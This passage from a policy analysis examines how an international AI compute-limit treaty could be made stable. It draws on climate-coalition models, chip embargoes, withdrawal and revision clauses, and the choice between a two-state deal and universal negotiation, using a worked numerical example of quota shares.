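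Models of climate agreements give some support to quotas that rise with expected growth. In *Dynamic Transfer Schemes and Stability of International Climate Coalitions*, Nagashima, Dellink and van Ierland found no stable coalition when they based permits on emissions in a fixed past year. When they allowed for expected growth in developing countries, two small coalitions became stable, one between the EU and China and the other between Japan and India. Both are far smaller than a global agreement. Basing quotas on growth forecasts would also give states a reason to exaggerate their expected growth.

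China's real prospects are uncertain. Europe 2031 forecasts that China will have about 15% of the world's compute, half the share the challenger expects here. A challenger that accepted that forecast would join at once. But Finke puts the American lead in AI models at only about seven months, so Chinese leaders could reasonably hope to catch up in capability long before they catch up in chips.

Members could also make staying out less attractive by refusing to sell chips to outsiders. The challenger would join without payment if this embargo reduced its expected 30 units to 25.4. The rest depend much more on imports. If the embargo reduced their expected 25 units to 11, they would accept a quota of 10, which is what grandfathering gives them. An embargo can therefore produce a stable agreement on very unequal terms. States that joined only because of the embargo would have a strong incentive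 to buy from Huawei or build their own chip industry, and to leave once they could.

Finus and colleagues observe that organisations such as NATO and the World Trade Organization may be more stable than environmental treaties because their benefits go only to members. A compute agreement that supplied chips only to members would have some of this advantage. But its safety benefits would still reach everyone, and a challenger that made its own chips would lose less by staying out.

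A challenger will want a revision clause that sets a date when it can ask for a larger quota, while a leader will fear that one concession will lead to more. Weikard and Dellink (2008), in *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations*, find that payments designed to hold a single agreement together are no longer optimal once states can renegotiate. Writing a schedule of quota increases into the treaty would avoid some of this bargaining, but it would lock in forecasts that may turn out badly wrong.

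Finke examined eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Most let a state leave. Finke proposes starting with a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to relax the limits. This might suit states that fear an indefinite ceiling, although they would have to sign before knowing the conditions.

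Easy withdrawal makes signing less risky but also makes other members' promises less valuable. The four-month notice period Finke recommends is shorter than those in roughly 70% of the 86 agreements in an earlier survey. If the leader thought there was a one in four chance that the challenger would soon leave, it might value safety at 15 instead of 20. With *w* at 0.2, it would still join, but it would gain only 0.8 units, too little to pay the challenger to sign.

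Doubts about promised access have a similar effect. The challenger needs access worth 4.6 units. If it sees a 50% chance that the leader will cut it off almost immediately, it will demand a promise of 9.2. A leader that intends to keep its word would expect to give up the full 9.2, but it has only 5.8 to spare. The two would then reach no deal, even though an honest leader and a trusting challenger could have made one. Deposits held in a third country, or several independent suppliers, could make a deal possible by making the promise more believable.

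### Two states first, or everyone at once?

In the example, a deal between the leader and the challenger alone is much easier. They hold 90 units between them. After allowing for the value of safety, the leader needs at least 55 and the challenger at least 20, which leaves 15 to bargain over. The rest need 24 to join, so a deal that includes them takes 99 of the 100 units and leaves only 1.

Speed is another argument for starting with two governments. Climate negotiators took more than twenty years to reach the Paris Agreement. If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would grow more than sixfold during two years of talks, and states would be building faster to improve their base shares. A surprise freeze between two governments would leave less time for such a buildup.

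Climate research also suggests that which states join matters more than how many. In the six-region model by Eyckmans and Finus, an agreement between the EU, China and the "rest of the world" region would achieve 84% of the possible welfare gain. An agreement between the United States, Japan, the EU and the former Soviet Union, roughly the group with limits under the original Kyoto Protocol, would achieve 5%, because it leaves out the regions where emissions are cheapest to cut. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* favours negotiating with the twenty or so largest emitters. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, cited research in its 2014 assessment suggesting that talks limited to the largest emitters may be more feasible, and that requiring key players to take part may make larger coalitions possible.

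Such a rule could be very useful for compute. If the treaty took effect only when both the leader and the challenger had ratified it, neither could stay out and benefit from the other's restraint. But requiring ratification by 190 states would give each of them a veto.

Separate agreements for different groups of states would be riskier for compute than for climate, because two AI blocs might each set a loose limit and keep racing. Climate groups can all cut emissions without threatening each other. In the model of climate agreements by Finus and colleagues, the best stable result came from four groups, including one of the United States, Brazil and several Asian economies, and another of the EU and China. Together the four groups achieved a third of the possible gain, provided members could vote to keep applicants out.

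Even a deal between the United States and China would need some other states from the start. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, a Dutch company makes the machines that print their finest circuits, and South Korea supplies much of their memory. If these suppliers stayed out, the United States and China could not be sure of keeping chips from anyone else. If the deal counted compute by territory, American and Chinese companies could also build data centers in countries that had not joined.

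The case for a universal negotiation is strongest for states that would otherwise have no say in the terms. If the leader and challenger made a deal first and kept their 90 units, the other states would have only 10 and would need another 14 to join. The two founders would already have most of the safety they wanted, so they would have little reason to give up that much. India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires all other members to give up such weapons. Indian governments have long called the treaty discriminatory. India might respond to a two-state compute deal in the same way, and it could one day have enough chips for its refusal to matter.

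Including more states would also make it harder for the founders to use safety as an excuse for protecting their lead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could halt dangerous development. It lists such institutes in the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. A network limited to that list would not include China or any African or Latin American state, so most of the world would have to trust inspectors from other countries.

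A universal negotiation would give every government a chance to hold out for more, and those with the least to lose from delay could hold out longest. The easiest way to satisfy them all would be to raise the total, which would weaken the limit. The Montreal Protocol avoided some of this by starting with 24 countries and the European Community, then paying others to join. But everyone's allowance under the protocol was eventually due to reach zero, so its founders had not taken any permanent share that newcomers would need.

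A two-state deal could leave room for later members if it limited the founders to 76 units and reserved 24 for everyone else. In the example, the founders could just about accept this, since together they need 75. They would have to either install fewer chips than they could or rent the reserved quota a year at a time, with the rent going into a fund for future members. The longer they rented it, the more their companies would depend on it, so the treaty would need to set a date in advance for switching the chips off.
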